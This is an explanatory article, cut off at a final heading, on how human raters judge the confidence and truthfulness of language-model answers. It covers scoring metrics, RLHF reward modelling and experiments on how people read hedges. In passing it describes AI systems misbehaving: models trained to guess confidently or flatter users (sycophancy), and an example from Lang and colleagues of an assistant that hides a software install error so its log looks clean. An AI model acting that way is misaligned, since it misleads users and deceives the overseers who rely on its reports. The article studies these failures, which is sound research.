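# How well human raters judge confidence and truthfulness in AI answers

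## What raters are asked to judge and how their judgments are scored

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to write answers in ordinary language. It can produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so the companies that build these models pay people to judge the answers. Papers call these people annotators, labelers or raters, and "rater" also covers experts who check answers in their own field and members of the public who vote. Developers use the ratings to train models, websites use them to rank models, and researchers use them to measure how often models are wrong. If raters regularly mistake a confident tone for a correct answer, that error affects the training, the rankings and the measurements.

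### Who the raters are and where their ratings go

The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. OpenAI wanted people who could spot harmful text and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. Its stated aims did not include skill at spotting false statements. By contrast, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, hired mainly US-based crowdworkers that year, more than 70% of them with a university education, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies build their models. Anthropic banned a few who did very poor work but did not filter the rest by agreement, as *Three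 Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes. Its researchers hoped that a large and varied set of ratings would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one.

Both companies wanted the ratings for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the version of Ouyang and colleagues, contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3, an older language model, to imitate them. Next, for some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. From these rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For each pair of answers, training reduces the quantity

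−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where x is the prompt, y₁ the answer the rater preferred, y₂ the other answer, r the reward model's score, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. (Statisticians know this as the Bradley-Terry model of paired choices.) A gap of 1 between two scores amounts to a prediction that a rater will pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Finally the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The reward model learns only from which answer a person chose. No separate verdict on truth enters the formula.

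The workforce has changed since then. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Mercor, which sells training data, says it has about 30,000 professionals on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). Many of these workers now write detailed criteria for a good answer as well as scoring answers.

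Raters do not always have the expertise a question needs. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that in December 2024 Google told GlobalLogic, which employs some of its raters, that they should no longer skip prompts outside their field. Google replied, according to Android Authority, that raters also give feedback on style and format and that their ratings matter in aggregate. That is fair up to a point, but averaging many ratings removes only random errors and cannot supply medical knowledge that none of the raters has.

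Public votes come mostly from Arena, a website called LMArena until January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and chooses the one that "best fits your needs", as Arena's *How It Works* puts it. Arena announced on 29 June 2026 that visitors had cast more than 82 million votes. Tests of factual accuracy use far fewer people and require more of each. *FActScore* (2023) measures how many of the statements in a model-written biography are supported. Its researchers paid freelance fact-checkers $15 to $25 an hour and required each to pass a two-hour qualification test first.

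### Four rating tasks

What a rater does with a model's answer depends on the task. Suppose someone asks a model which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the model replies, "I think it was Virgil van Dijk." The scorer was Wout Weghorst. The question comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions built at OpenAI and described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024).

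In one task, raters judge how sure an answer sounds, or its assertiveness. This depends on the wording, not on whether the answer is true. A rater can correctly report that "I think" is a mild hedge while knowing nothing about the subject.

Judging whether the answer is true, without looking anything up, is much harder. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants a question with a model's answer and asked them to estimate the probability that it was right. Participants who rated trivia answers were told not to look them up. Such an estimate reflects both the rater's own knowledge and their impression of the prose, or only the impression if they know nothing about the topic.

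A rater who checks the answer against sources can in principle find out that van Dijk did not score, but the result depends on how they search. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), annotators looked for evidence in PubMed, a database of biomedical articles, and marked a claim unverifiable if they found nothing after three minutes. They might have labelled the same claim differently if they had searched for ten minutes.

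The remaining task is preference rating, in which raters judge which of two answers is better or how good a single answer is. It is the usual task in RLHF and on Arena. In a *Guardian* account reproduced in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, one GlobalLogic worker described reading a prompt with two responses, choosing the one that best fitted the guidelines and marking violations. Truth is one of several considerations in this task, and the instructions set its weight. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to put helpfulness first when rating answers for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeler could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders under the two sets of instructions while judging the facts the same way. Researchers can avoid this by asking about correctness and preference separately,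 as *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) did, but a plain vote for the better answer does not separate them.

### False, fabricated, unsupported and unverifiable claims

The claim "Van Dijk scored the goal" is false because good evidence contradicts it. A fabricated claim concerns something that does not exist, such as a journal article that nobody wrote, cited with authors and page numbers. Fabrications are hard to check because no document is likely to contradict them, so the checker has only a search that found nothing.

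Whether a claim is unsupported depends on the source it is checked against. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose asking whether an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the statement. In their example, a paragraph with George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music* supports the statement that he was 25 when it came out. A paragraph with only his date of birth does not, even though the statement is true. A source that is wrong can also support a false statement. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures.

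A claim is unverifiable if it is too vague or subjective to check, or if the available evidence does not settle it. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example "*All My Sons* has key themes." Song and colleagues also had people check 320 claims from model answers against web search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42% or so. Song and colleagues then merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" class, as other factuality measures do. Reading "unsupported" as "false" would therefore give about sixteen times as many falsehoods as the checkers found.

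Careful people also disagree about what counts as support. For *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), three students labeled 786 statements from model-written biographies and were unanimous on 685. In one case, they disagreed about whether articles describing Ramesses III's defense of Egypt were enough to support a claim that he established stability.

The rules differ most over answers that express doubt. SimpleQA marks an answer that contradicts the reference as incorrect even if it is hedged, but counts "I don't know" as not attempted. The annotation rules of *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting hallucinations, count only inventions presented as fact as hallucinations and class a hedged wrong answer as an ordinary error. The annotation rules of *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), a study of automated judges, mark a refusal as incorrect.

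| Source | Wrong and confident | Wrong with a hedge | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues (SimpleQA) | incorrect | incorrect | not attempted |
| *Halluscoring 2026* | hallucination, if invented | error | error |
| *A Tale of Two Error Categories* | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |

Under the last set of rules, a model scores no better for admitting that it doesn't know. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) argues more broadly that most hallucination research checks only whether the output is correct, so it does not distinguish wrong answers given with high confidence from wrong answers that express suitable doubt.

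### Calibration, discrimination and the errors they hide

When a rater gives a probability, researchers can compare it with what turned out to be true. The rater is well calibrated if, of all the answers to which they gave 75%, about 75% are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. Steyvers and colleagues sort the ratings into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

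ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of ratings in bin m, |Bₘ| is the number of ratings in that bin, and N is the total number of ratings. A score of zero is perfect. Overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size get the same score.

Discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Its usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in some papers), which is the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer got the higher confidence. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Ties normally count as half, although the formula that Steyvers and colleagues print counts them as zero.

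The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, reflects both qualities. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In a hypothetical set of ten answers, seven are right and three are wrong. Rater A knows that the model is right about 70% of the time and gives every answer 70%. Rater B can tell right answers from wrong ones but is too cautious, giving each right answer 90% and each wrong one 30%.

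| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the seven right answers | 70% | 90% |
| Confidence in the three wrong answers | 70% | 30% |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.16 |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.034 |

Rater A's ratings are useless for deciding which answers to trust, even though A's calibration error is zero. If A accepts every answer rated above 50%, A accepts all three wrong answers. These are false acceptances, and the false acceptance rate is their share of all wrong answers, here 100%. If A accepts only answers rated above 70%, A rejects all seven right answers. These are false rejections, and their share of all right answers, the false rejection rate, is also 100%. Every cut-off for A produces one kind of error or the other, whereas any cut-off for B between 30% and 90% produces neither.

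The balance between the two errors also affects measured accuracy. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, used an automated judge that rejected answers a human would accept far more often than it accepted answers a human would reject. With human grading, measured accuracy would have been 2.6 points higher on one set of questions and 4.6 points higher on another. A single annotator did the human grading.

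Models share Rater A's problem to some extent. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects AUC values from earlier work on models' confidence in their own factual answers, and most lie between 0.70 and 0.85. These values are well above chance, but in one of the paper's examples, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also discards more than half of the valid ones. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that calibration error, which researchers adopted from classification tasks, also misses failures in work where a model must repeatedly decide whether to act, check or ask for help.

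### Agreement, accuracy and gold labels

All of these scores can be computed only when the correct answers are known. When they aren't, researchers often report how often raters agree with one another instead. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. Those in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, agreed on about 72%, where coin flips would give 50%. Taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers only from 72% to 77%. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters chose among four texts, and researchers and paid labelers agreed 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. The researchers noted that such comparisons have no unambiguous right answer.

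Low agreement is a warning, but high agreement proves less than one might expect. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of labels. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce and runs from 0 at chance level to 1, was only 0.067, because nearly every label was "correct". Two raters who each approved 96% of items at random would agree about 92% of the time without reading any of them. (An alternative statistic that adjusts for such lopsided labels gave 0.853, so the choice of statistic matters a good deal.)

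Some statistical methods estimate each rater's error rate from patterns of agreement alone, assuming that raters make mistakes independently. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examines one of these methods with AI models as the readers. When the readers share an error, their agreement on a false claim can look like evidence that the claim is true, and the method can then underestimate how often they agree on falsehoods. The same reasoning applies to people, since five raters who are all misled by the same confident paragraph will agree perfectly.

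Agreement also depends on the instructions. *Multimodal RewardBench* reports that unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75% after its instructions were rewritten following pilot rounds. The judgments may also have become more accurate, but agreement figures don't measure accuracy. Some ratings may not reflect an opinion at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data, and the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

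Scoring accuracy therefore requires a gold label, a verdict the researchers treat as correct. For SimpleQA, one trainer wrote a question and an answer with a link to a source, and a second trainer answered the question without seeing the first answer. The researchers kept a question only if the two answers matched and the trainers had found sources on two different websites. A third trainer then answered 1,000 of the remaining questions. Wei and colleagues used the mismatches that exposed real faults to estimate an error rate of about 3% for their gold answers, though *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) later found enough problems to rebuild the set.

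Preference judgments have no source to check against, so their gold labels usually come from additional raters. For one check, *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, kept only comparisons on which all three annotators agreed. This makes the labels less noisy but the test easier, because it excludes the pairs annotators disagreed on.

Even when experts do the labeling, the gold label for a solution's final answer can be solid while the gold label for its reasoning is open to dispute. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), physicists labeled step-by-step solutions to physics problems, and two AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, independently labeled the same solutions by debate. The two sets of labels agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 95.6% of cases and on whether the solution contained an error in 79.3%. When the physicists and the models both identified a first wrong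 step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance.

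## Why ratings can reward confidence over truth

Training on human ratings pushes a model towards answers that raters score highly. If raters like a confident tone and miss most errors, a model gets higher ratings by sounding sure than by admitting doubt, even though nobody intended this. A few lines of algebra make the argument precise and show which facts about raters it depends on.

### What a reward model can learn from choices

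Under the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between two answers' rewards matters, so adding 10 to every reward would change no prediction. The formula also runs backwards, from choices to rewards. If P is the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, the gap between their rewards equals the log-odds of that choice:

r(A) − r(B) = ln( P / (1 − P) )

If raters prefer A 60% of the time, the fitted gap is about 0.41. If they split evenly, it is zero.

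Suppose someone asks for an obscure mathematician's birthday, and a model answers "7 March" one time and "12 October" another. One of the dates is right, but raters who don't look it up will split evenly, so both answers get the same fitted reward. Comparisons with other answers don't help. If each date beats "I don't know" 80% of the time, each gets a reward about 1.39 higher than "I don't know", and the same reasoning applies to any third answer. So if raters' choices don't vary with truth once the wording is fixed, the fitted reward can't vary with truth either. More ratings of the same kind would only measure the raters' taste in wording more precisely.

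Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a related result about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They divide the answers to a prompt into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user, and show that only comparisons between the two groups can create a reward gap between them. The same proof would work for confident and hedged answers. The gap depends on the average log-odds of winning across these mixed pairs, not on the share of comparisons won, so a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose confident answers win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth the confident answer contains an obvious error and wins only 1% of the time. Confident answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is slightly lower than that of hedged answers.

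Reinforcement learning can turn raters' slight preference for confident answers into a large change in a model's behavior. In the idealized version that Shapira and colleagues analyze, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favors answers with higher rewards. If a model is confident half the time and hedges half the time, and raters prefer the confident version 60% of the time, the trained model will be confident 60% of the time with β = 1 and about 88% of the time with β = 5.

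This derivation assumes unlimited ratings and a reward model that can fit any pattern in them. Real reward models have to generalize from limited data, which could help or hurt. A reward model with some factual knowledge might learn, from questions that raters can check, that accurate answers get higher ratings, and apply this to questions they can't check. It might equally learn that answers with precise dates get higher ratings, and reward such answers whether or not the dates are correct.

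### How many errors raters must catch

Raters usually catch some errors, and an illustrative model with invented numbers shows how many they need to catch. A confident answer is correct with probability p. If it is wrong, the rater catches the error with probability d, the detection rate. A confident answer scores 0 if the rater catches an error and 1 otherwise, while a hedged answer always scores h. On average, a confident answer earns

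p + (1 − p)(1 − d) = 1 − (1 − p)d

Hedging pays only if h is larger than this, which means

d > (1 − h) / (1 − p)

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being correct (p = 0.6) and gets a rating of 0.7 if it is hedged (h = 0.7). If it is stated confidently, it gets 1 unless the rater catches an error, in which case it gets 0. Hedging then gets a higher average rating only if raters catch more than 75% of errors (d > 0.75). If they catch two errors in three, confident answers still get higher ratings on average.

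The detection rate d also affects how far anyone can trust the answers that raters accept. If a share p of confident answers is correct, then a share (1 − p)(1 − d) is wrong but accepted, so errors make up (1 − p)(1 − d) / (1 − (1 − p)d) of accepted answers.

| Share of errors caught (d) | Average score, confident | Score, hedged | Errors among accepted confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 40% |
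| 25% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 33% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 25% |
| 75% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 14% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 6% |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0% |

If raters caught half of the wrong answers, a developer who looked only at the ratings would think the model was right 80% of the time, when it was actually right 60% of the time.

By the same inequality, a confident answer scores better on average than a hedged one whenever the model's chance of being right, p, is above 1 − (1 − h)/d. This threshold equals h, or 70% in the example, if raters catch every error, and it falls to 40% if they catch half. If they catch 30% or fewer, a confident answer scores at least as well as a hedged one even when it is certain to be wrong.

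The model leaves out raters who reject true answers, and it gives every hedged answer the same score whether or not its guess is right. It also treats all errors as equally easy to catch, which probably makes ratings look more reliable than they are. Training raises the probability of high-scoring answers, and the wrong answers that score highly are the ones raters miss, so the share of errors that raters catch would tend to fall as training goes on.

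Raters could in theory solve the problem without catching any errors. If they knew that the model was right 60% of the time on such questions, they could give every confident answer 0.6, which is less than the 0.7 for hedging. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study the general case, in which raters see only part of what a model did. In their example, an assistant fails to install some software and hides the error message, and a user who takes a clean log as a good sign prefers this to a visible failure. Lang and colleagues prove that training on such ratings favors the behavior that looks best to the rater, which need not be the best behavior. This gap disappears if the rater knows exactly how the model behaves and reasons perfectly, which they call unrealistic. Training also keeps changing the model, so a rater's knowledge of its error rate goes out of date.

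### Scoring rules that make honesty pay

A proper scoring rule scores stated probabilities so that people get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. One example is the Brier score, which squares the distance between the stated probability and the outcome. Someone who is 60% sure of an answer can expect a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.40 for saying 100%. Without the squaring, the expected penalty would be 0.48 for saying 60% and only 0.40 for saying 100%, so the person would score better by exaggerating.

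Most tests of language models ask for answers, not probabilities, and give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is always better. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. In the detection-rate model, this grading corresponds to d = 1 and h = 0. Catching every error therefore does not remove the incentive to guess if admitting ignorance scores no better than a mistake.

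Penalizing wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is better than abstaining, which earns zero, only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t), which is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind for automatic recognition systems in 1970. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of such threshold scores.

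These penalties work as intended only if the grader catches every mistake. If raters catch only half of the wrong answers and give full marks to the rest, a penalty of 3 produces a threshold of 50% instead of 75%. Restoring the 75% threshold would take a penalty of 7.

### Kalai and colleagues on guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this reasoning to explain why models invent facts. They first argue that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, produces errors even when the text contains none. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. They expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once.

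Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. But according to Kalai and colleagues, the tests on which developers compete reward guessing, just as an exam with no penalty for wrong answers does. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that adding more hallucination tests would not outweigh these incentives, and propose that the main benchmarks state a penalty in each question. (Their preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2. As Moon points out, their own formula gives 3.)

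Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. If each correct answer earned one point and each mistake lost one, o4-mini would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5.

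They also tested a simple safeguard on four models that were at or near the frontier in early 2026. Each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 71% to 61%. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score, and Gemini's went from 0.46 to 0.55.

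How much the incentive to guess matters depends on how many errors are guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that wrong answers need not come from guessing, since models also repeat common human misconceptions. A model that is 95% sure of a misconception should still state it under a penalty of 9 for wrong answers. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) describes small models fine-tuned to abstain based on their own token probabilities, and identifies confidently wrong facts as the method's main limitation.

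There is also little evidence that benchmark scoring causes much of the problem. Kalai and colleagues say developers optimize scores throughout development, including when they choose data and algorithms, but don't measure how much this adds to hallucination. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so developers sometimes accept a lower score. The 2025 preprint also cites evidence that RLHF has reduced some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. One possible reason is that raters recognize many of these, which would make d high.

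Moon's experiments suggest that stating the penalty may not be enough. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, an extra line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but instead reduced it by less than one percentage point. The wording of the instruction therefore affected abstention far more than the threshold did. Larger models may do better, since the four that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. Even so, without the safeguard, all four would have scored higher at penalties of 3 and 9 by never answering. Neither study shows what would happen if developers selected and trained frontier models under such penalties for several years.

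Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. They also acknowledge that their three categories of correct, wrong and abstaining have no place for "I would guess". The second limit matters for human ratings because a hedged answer can still contain a useful guess.

### Which assumptions need evidence

The algebra doesn't determine the size of d, which will depend on the subject, the rater's knowledge and whether the rater looks anything up. A rater might spot a wrong capital city at once but miss a wrong drug dose every time, so a single figure for d can hide large differences between topics.

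It also doesn't show how h compares with the score of a confident error. The illustrative model gives a caught error 0, but raters may be more lenient, especially when they are judging style and helpfulness as well as truth. WildBench, the tenth benchmark in Kalai and colleagues' survey, uses AI models to grade answers to real users' requests. Its instructions give 5 or 6 out of 10 to a fair answer with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to an answer that doesn't meaningfully help the user, which could include "I don't know". If human raters score answers like this, admitting ignorance will score worse on average than a confident guess, however often they catch errors. If they instead give a caught error −1, hedging scores better on average in the example once d exceeds 0.375, half the original requirement.

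Whether ratings reward confidence over truth also depends on whether raters find out about errors before they give a score. Kalai and colleagues observe that people learn the value of expressing uncertainty outside school, where mistakes have consequences. Suppose raters catch half of all errors immediately and learn of half the rest before they rate. They then know about 75% of errors when they give a score, which is the break-even point in the example. Someone who follows a model's travel directions may discover a mistake within the hour, but a contractor who scores an answer and moves on to the next won't learn of a missed error unless somebody tells them.

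## Experiments on how people read confidence in an answer

Raters who can't check an answer can still judge it by its wording. Several experiments have measured how much wording affects people's confidence in an answer, and a few studies have tested whether a model's wording gives any indication of whether its answer is correct.

### How much a model's explanation conveys

Steyvers and colleagues compared a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". To measure readers' confidence, they showed 122 participants 40 questions each, with the model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and asked them to estimate the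 chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly.

The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUC values between 0.75 and 0.78. The participants scored 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing would give 0.5. They were also less well calibrated, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models. Part of that overestimate may come from the choice of questions, since participants couldn't have known that this set was unusually hard. But the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling which answers were right.

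In a second experiment, 179 other participants saw rewritten explanations. Each began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. Some then explained the answer at length, some gave a brief reason, and some ended after the opening statement, which was about nine words long. Participants' confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty, and it also rose with length. The long explanations had median lengths of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, but left participants no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the opening statement alone did (AUC 0.54 against 0.57).

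The stated certainty in this experiment was unrelated to the model's real confidence, because each question appeared about equally often in every style. To estimate what would happen if the two matched, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" on a question where the model's confidence was low. Among these ratings, the gaps between model and reader narrowed for both calibration and discrimination. This was a simulation, and its ratings came from people who had often seen mismatched wording. People who used a model whose wording was always reliable might learn to trust it more.

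Matching the wording did not help participants give better answers of their own. On the multiple-choice questions, they also had to choose an answer after seeing the model's, and they adopted the model's choice 82% of the time. They could see when an answer was doubtful, but when they overrode it they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions.

### Whether people act on the wording

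*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used a game to study whether people decide to use an answer, rather than how likely they think it is to be correct. A fictional AI agent called Marvin answers hard questions about capital cities, and the player either relies on the answer or chooses to look it up later. In the first version, 25 players saw 106 questions each, with only the opening words of Marvin's reply. They relied nearly 90% of the time on both emphatic openings, such as "I'm certain it's", and plain ones, such as "The answer is". They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged ones. A model therefore doesn't have to claim certainty for people to rely on its answers.

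In three further versions, each with 25 new players, Marvin gave full answers over 50 rounds, and players learned after each round how they had done. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. When Marvin was emphatic only about right answers and hedged only wrong ones, players averaged 97%. In the overconfident version, Marvin was emphatic about five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and then became reliable. Players averaged 76% in those rounds and only 86% afterwards. In the underconfident version, Marvin hedged five right answers instead. Scores fell further at first, to 66%, but then recovered to 98%.

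The overconfident errors also changed how players read hedges. Players relied on 9% of Marvin's hedged answers, compared with 3% in the control setting, even though every hedged answer in this version was wrong. Zhou and colleagues call these effects long-term, though the game had only 30 rounds and 25 players. They also removed the worst-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't trying, so the remaining players may read cues better than most people do.

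It is also unclear whether the players relied on Marvin too much. During the overconfident rounds, 66% of emphatic answers were right, so relying on one earned 0.32 points on average, while looking up the answer earned none. A player who couldn't tell which emphatic answers were wrong would have done best by relying on all of them, and the players relied on 81%.

How people read hedges also varies by language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) repeated the first version of the game with bilingual speakers of French, German and Japanese, 45 for each language, who played half of it in English. Players relied on emphatic openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The English figure is far below the earlier 90%, so the level of reliance depends on the players and the phrases.

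Players were more willing to rely on answers with a marker of confidence, including hedges, in Japanese than in English. This makes sense because Japanese speakers hedge routinely, and GPT-4o did too. Weak phrases made up 59% of its confidence phrases in Japanese, compared with about 4% in English. Hedges that common give little information about any particular answer. Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk of relying on an emphatic error from GPT-4o at 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. They multiplied reliance on emphatic answers by the share of those answers that were wrong, which assumes that people rely on wrong emphatic answers as often as on correct ones.

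*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) let people use any source they liked, whereas players in the games above had little besides the wording to go on. In this preregistered experiment, 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For two groups, the system hedged a random half of its answers. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

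First-person hedges made participants less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. These participants also answered more accurately than a group that saw no hedges. In an exploratory analysis, the gain came from participants accepting fewer wrong answers. The impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. Participants may have read "There is uncertainty" as a remark about medicine rather than about the system, though the experiment can't confirm that.

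The improvement probably came from participants being able to look things up, since a random hedge contains no information about whether an answer is right. A hedge that makes someone check an answer may prevent an error if the answer is wrong, and takes only a little time if it is correct. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants had little knowledge of their own to use, and their answers were no better even when the hedge happened to match the model's confidence.

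### What "likely" means to different readers

Readers who notice a hedge still have to decide how much doubt it expresses. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people in the United States to assign probabilities to 14 common phrases. Participants read sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and chose the probability they thought Sonia had in mind, from 0 to 100 in steps of five. On average, the most common answer for a phrase accounted for only 27.6% of responses. Two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer for the same phrase 17.6% of the time.

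This overstates the disagreement, because ratings of 70 and 75 count as a mismatch. An individual's average for a phrase was typically about nine points from the group's average, and the group as a whole put the phrases in a consistent order. Participants' own knowledge also had little effect on their ratings. When the sentences concerned facts they could judge for themselves, such as the capital of Peru, their agreement with the group fell by only 0.9 points. For the ten language models in the same study, it fell by 4.3 points on average, and the models tended to read the same phrase as less confident when the statement was false. This is a reason for caution when using a model to judge how confident an answer sounds.

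Older studies also found that people tend to rank probability words in the same order but differ in the probabilities they assign to them. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects several of these studies. In a 1967 study, people put "likely" at 72% on average, and in a 1982 study the middle half of responses ran from 55% to 85%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a synthesis of 20 studies covering 52 expressions, which found broad agreement on most of them, with "possible" as the notable exception. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) gives a range of 17% to 89% for "possible", with an average of 42%. It adds that people take such words to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. A "possible" stroke may therefore sound more likely than a "possible" rash when each is described as a side effect, even if the speaker means the same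 probability.

Two careful raters can therefore judge the same hedged answer differently without either being mistaken about the facts. If both accept answers they think are at least 60% likely to be right, a rater who takes "likely" to mean 55% will reject an answer hedged with that word, and a rater who takes it to mean 85% will accept it.

Ratings of hedges written by models are even messier. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had GPT-5, Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write answers at five levels of confidence, then paid online workers to score 10,000 of them from 0 to 100, with five scores per answer. Tao and colleagues then discarded every score more than one standard deviation from their most reliable workers' average for that level. Only 12,762 of the 50,000 scores remained, and only 1,622 answers kept the three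 scores needed for the final test set. Carelessness explains some of this, since some workers gave 100 to outright refusals to answer. The rest probably includes honest disagreement, so the filtered dataset makes readers look more uniform than they are.

### Whether models' hedges are worth reading

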